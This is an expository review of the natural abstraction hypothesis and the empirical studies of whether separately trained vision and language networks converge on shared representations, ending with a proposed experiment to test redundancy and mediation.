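So by 2021 an informed person would have expected separately trained image networks to be similar, particularly in their simplest features, and to become more similar as they improved. For the natural abstraction hypothesis to count as a novel success, it would have to predict agreement between much less similar systems, or predict which concepts systems will share and which they won't.

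### Wentworth's testing project

In 2021 Wentworth set aside six months to work on testing the hypothesis and outlined three kinds of experiment. The first was to simulate a physical system in detail and check whether a short summary contains everything relevant to distant parts of it. The second was to check whether such summaries match the concepts people use. The third was to train networks in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the networks. He ultimately wanted an instrument that could measure the abstractions in any environment, as a thermometer measures temperature.

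He warned that direct calculation would be far too slow, so the first step would be to find better algorithms. One reviewer complained that the announcement didn't explain what would count as success or failure.

The project's main result was the Telephone Theorem. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's six-month progress report, mostly explains his reasoning, and the work has remained largely theoretical since. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full time. Most of the evidence about trained networks has therefore come from people who were not trying to test Wentworth's mathematics.

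### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes, including some trained only on images and some only on text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and better networks recover more of the reality behind them.

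Their measure depends on which items a network treats as alike. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, 1,024 pairs in all. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the share of these neighbours that match:

score = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*(picture *i*) ∩ *N*(caption *i*)| / *k*

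Here *n* is the number of pairs, *k* is 10, and *N* is the set of *k* nearest neighbours. Two identical representations would score 1, and two unrelated ones about 0.01.

The highest score was 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Scores rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks also resembled each other more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

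They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. If it learns perfectly, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* is

log [ P(*a* and *b* close together) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ] + constant

For example, if gulls and waves each account for 1 per cent of observations, and the two make up 0.5 per cent of nearby pairs, the ratio in the brackets is 50. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one description. The two descriptions then occur together as often as the two pictures, so the ratio for text is also 50. A vision network and a language model that had both learned perfectly would therefore assign the same similarities, apart from the constant.

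This conclusion predicts what the similarities should be, which makes it much more specific than the claim that minds share concepts. But real pictures and captions don't meet the condition. A picture can have many different captions, and a sentence about freedom of speech has no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that the information common to both inputs limits how closely the networks can match. As they expected, more detailed captions led to higher scores.

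### Correcting the similarity scores

A network's size can raise some similarity scores even if its concepts haven't changed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Representations with more dimensions produce more chance correlations when the sample is small. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score.

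Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and find the threshold *c* that only 5 per cent of scores exceed. The corrected score is

(raw score − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

or 0 if the raw score is below *c*. With a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, for instance, the corrected score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

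Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. For a popular measure that compares all the similarities in the sample at once, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, which is still a trend but a much weaker one. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, and that the evidence for wider convergence was mostly an effect of network size.

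*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes two questions, because the nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. To separate the two, the paper connects all 1,024 items by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins them all, and counts how many links the vision and language trees share. This global measure also rose with the size of the trained networks, and its correlation with the nearest-neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

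That correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the new measure is also partly local. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link between an item and its single nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

Their results on distances are clearer. They gave each link that both networks shared a weight of

exp( −|log(*d*₁/*d*₂)| / τ )

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If τ is 0.1, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one network has a weight of about 0.39. At this setting, the local score kept 39 per cent of its original value and the global score 35 per cent. At a τ of 0.01, both kept less than 6 per cent.

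Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so the fall alone is weak evidence. But the increase in scores with network size also leveled off. As vision and language networks improve, they become more similar in which items they place close together, but hardly more similar in the distances between those items.

### Larger samples

In a sample of only 1,024 items, an item may have the same neighbours in two networks because the sample contains nothing closer. If the sample contains only three cars, the other two will probably be neighbours of the first in both networks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

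With more items available, each network finds closer matches, but the matches are of different kinds. For a photograph of a car, the vision network may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Larger samples make the test harder, which should lower any score, but pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on them. The drop therefore comes mostly from differences between vision networks and language models.

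When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhoods at 1 per cent of the sample, agreement stayed about the same at every sample size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the original study had measured broad categories. The advantage of stronger language models also disappeared with ten neighbours out of a million but returned with neighbourhoods of 1 per cent. The same objection applies to Gröger's and You's studies, which used the original 1,024 pairs.

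Convergence may also have stopped increasing with capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs, including many models newer than those in the 2024 study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than their average did. On two measures closer to predicting text, the old trend partly continued.

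A final test used captions of up to 500 words to check whether short captions explained the weak agreement between pictures and text. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the ranking of all distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two good vision networks.

Natural latents offer one way to interpret these results, if we treat a picture and its caption as the two observations. If the picture shows a car, either observation reveals this, so the fact is nearly redundant. The car's pose is usually clear only from the picture, and its model may be clear only from the caption. The theory would then guarantee agreement about cars but not about poses or models, which is roughly what Koepke and colleagues found.

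But this is a weak success, because Huh and colleagues had already said, without using natural latents, that shared information would limit agreement. The results with long captions fit the theory less well, since a longer caption reveals more of the picture and should make more details redundant. But they don't contradict the theory, because it concerns whether one representation determines another and doesn't require similar distances.

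### Translation without paired examples

If two networks arrange the same items in nearly the same way, we should be able to match their arrangements without knowing in advance which items correspond, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of Europe by the shape of the coast. Rishi Jha and colleagues tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) with embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent texts. Their system receives embeddings of different texts from two networks and isn't told which embeddings have the same meaning.

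The method learns one translation from the first network's embeddings to the second's, and another back. Training favours translations that look like real embeddings from the other network and that return each embedding to roughly where it started after a round trip. For the best pairs of networks, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 is perfect. They also identified the right match among about 8,000 candidates every time, whereas a random guess would be right about once in 8,000.

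This is more impressive than a high similarity score, because the method could hardly succeed if the two arrangements were unrelated. An earlier method by Luca Moschella and colleagues connected an English encoder to a French decoder, but it needed a set of reference items whose counterparts were known in advance.

However, the main experiments translated between text-embedding networks, which learn from similar documents. The experiments' success fits Koepke's finding that networks agree much more closely when they take the same kind of input. Koepke and colleagues point out that matching pictures with text in this way has worked only in restricted settings, such as sets of 100 image categories. Translation is good evidence that text networks share a detailed structure, but it doesn't show that the structure comes from the world rather than from the way people write.

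### Individual features

The natural abstraction hypothesis also implies that networks share individual concepts, which measures of overall similarity can't show. Researchers usually look for such concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each of the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active for legal language and another for the names of rivers.

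In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues reported matching units in a range of vision networks and called them Rosetta neurons. In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare language models. They paired features that were active on the same words, and found that these features were arranged more similarly in the two models than randomly paired ones. Both results are evidence for shared concepts, but we can't learn how many features have no match by studying only the pairs that match best.

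For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, changing only the random starting point. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

This limits what comparisons between models can show. If two dictionaries for one model disagree about most features, a disagreement between two models may come from the dictionaries. The result is still a problem for the hypothesis, because if each network contained a definite list of concepts, a good method should find nearly the same list every time. Either sparse autoencoders aren't good enough yet, or there are many equally good ways to divide a network's knowledge into pieces.

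### Shared data and shared design

Most of the agreement described so far can be explained by the networks having learned from similar material. People photograph the things they write about, and they put both on the internet. In Huh and colleagues' study, vision networks trained on pictures with captions agreed more with language models than other vision networks did, and their agreement fell after further training to classify pictures. Training data and objectives therefore clearly matter, but this doesn't rule out that the structure of the world matters too.

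Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, then made a second arrangement using language models trained only on text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours. This supports the idea that pictures and text reflect a common world, and explaining the match doesn't require a theory of abstraction beyond co-occurrence statistics.

Similar designs may contribute too. The networks in the 204 pairs studied by Gröger and by You are all transformers. The older work on image networks covered a wider range of designs, so a common design can't fully explain the convergence there. Huh and colleagues add that researchers tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

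Unlike the natural abstraction hypothesis, the three other explanations are all known to operate. Size inflated the global scores, small samples hid the disagreement about details, and every network in these studies learned from material that people had selected. Once we allow for these effects, networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text still agree about broad categories, and networks that receive the same kind of input agree in finer detail. Both findings are likely if the hypothesis is true, but they are also likely if similar systems learn similar things from similar data, so the likelihood ratio is not much above 1.

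The strongest case that the hypothesis made an advance prediction is the agreement between networks trained separately on pictures and on text. The broad claim was public by 2021, when few people had measured such agreement. But Wentworth's mathematics did not give a figure for how much agreement to expect, and the more specific mathematics of Huh and colleagues relied on a condition that real captions do not meet.

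### Whether concepts depend on the observer

A critic on LessWrong has argued that when two systems share a concept, the reason is almost always that the systems are alike. If one system has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first will develop a concept of blue. Nobody would treat this as a refutation of the hypothesis, because the cameras explain the difference. Different goals can also lead to different concepts. In an imaginary game on a screen of pixels, one player might need to track the top and bottom halves of the screen, and another the outer rim and the middle square.

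If defenders can dismiss a failure to converge by citing any difference in senses, surroundings, resources or goals, the hypothesis covers only systems that were similar to begin with. Mathematicians once defended Euler's formula for polyhedra in a similar way, by excluding each counterexample in turn. The critic therefore asked defenders what they would accept as strong evidence against the hypothesis.

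One defender of the hypothesis said it would count against it if AI systems, described in terms of natural latents or something similar, did not converge in how they represent reality. The defender added that the hypothesis is true under a restricted set of assumptions, and that the question is how restricted. Unless someone states those assumptions first, defenders can explain away almost any failure.

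Another defender gave a better answer, arguing that a system could in principle do without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating every particle, but would need exponentially more computation or data, so highly capable systems should use them. The defender also said the hypothesis implies a discrete set of abstractions, so we shouldn't find different systems using concepts spread along a continuum. This prediction could turn out to be false. Alice and Bob's bands for biased coins are already a case where two good models agree about a continuous quantity but divide it differently, and the results on sparse autoencoders suggest such cases may be common.

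Some of the critic's examples have good replies. If both players use the same screen and each has to predict the other, both need all four concepts. Cultures have measured length in metres, yards and cubits, so none of these units is a natural abstraction, but they all measure distance. Yudkowsky draws a different distinction. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the AI itself. For example, an AI might have no concept of something being "easy to understand", because easiness isn't a feature of its surroundings.

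A second critic argued more generally that networks learn from photographs, text and code, which people produced at a human scale. Adding satellite images and medical scans wouldn't solve the problem, because people designed satellites and scanners to record what interested them. Even temperature, the standard example, depends on a choice of scale, since the positions of individual molecules still matter over a short enough time.

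We can't tell from present networks whether they converge on the world or on a human view of it, as the argument claims, but this doesn't show that a network trained on very different data would fail to converge. Nayebi's theorem suggests that convergence will depend on which tasks the agents share, because it guarantees agreement only about distinctions that affect performance on those tasks.

### Testing mediation and redundancy

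None of the studies above measured whether anything inside a network satisfies the two conditions for a natural latent, and nobody seems to have published such a test. Wentworth and Lorell tried to use natural latents in a trained network for their image editor, but they didn't measure how well the latents met the conditions.

Similarity scores are a poor test of the theory because it allows any relabelling, so two networks can fit it and still score low. Two networks may also score high because they have similar distances, even if no variable is recoverable from each part of the data.

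Redundancy would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could check how reliably they can recover a feature of a language model, such as the topic of an article, from each half of the article alone. Mediation is harder because it requires that, once the topic is known, the first half gives no further help in predicting the second. The halves of real articles also share names, style and dates, and a single feature will almost never account for all of that.

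An artificial world avoids this difficulty. Suppose researchers generate short match reports in two halves that share nothing except certain yes-or-no facts, each with equally likely answers. They make two collections:

| | Shared facts | Errors in the second half | Information shared by the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reports | 1 | none | 1 bit |
| Blurred reports | 2 | each fact wrong with probability 0.11 | 1 bit |

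With an error rate of 0.11, the two halves of a report share only half a bit about each fact instead of one bit, so the total shared information is the same in both collections. Knowing the first half of a report is therefore equally useful for predicting the second half in either collection.

The researchers would then train networks of several designs to compress each report into a code that can hold two yes-or-no answers, and to use that code to generate each half of the report separately. Training would penalize some networks more for mistakes about the first half and others more for mistakes about the second. The researchers would then try to read each network's version of the facts from the other networks' codes.

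The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell gives a reason to expect more agreement between networks trained on the clear reports than between those trained on the blurred ones. Fitting the same data would not by itself explain this difference. In the clear reports, each fact is redundant, so any network whose code explains everything the halves share must contain it, and translating between such codes loses nothing. In the blurred reports, neither half's version of a fact can be fully recovered from the other half, and the theorem allows a loss of up to half a bit per fact. Networks that favour opposite halves should come close to that limit, because each has room for only one version.

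The experiment would show whether trained networks come close enough to the theorem's conditions for the numbers to be useful, since the theorem can't fail the test if those conditions hold exactly. A statistician might also guess that errors in the reports would cause disagreement, so success would only justify a harder test on ordinary language models.

For that test, researchers would calculate the redundancy of several thousand features using one model alone, then predict which of them can be read from a second model with a different design and different training text, ideally from another language and culture. They should compare features that are equally common, equally strong and equally useful for predicting words, since those qualities would make a feature appear in both models anyway. If the redundant features appeared in the second model more reliably than the others, researchers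 could use the mathematics to identify shared concepts that they could not identify from a general expectation of similarity. If features recoverable from only one half appeared just as reliably, redundancy would not explain why concepts converge.
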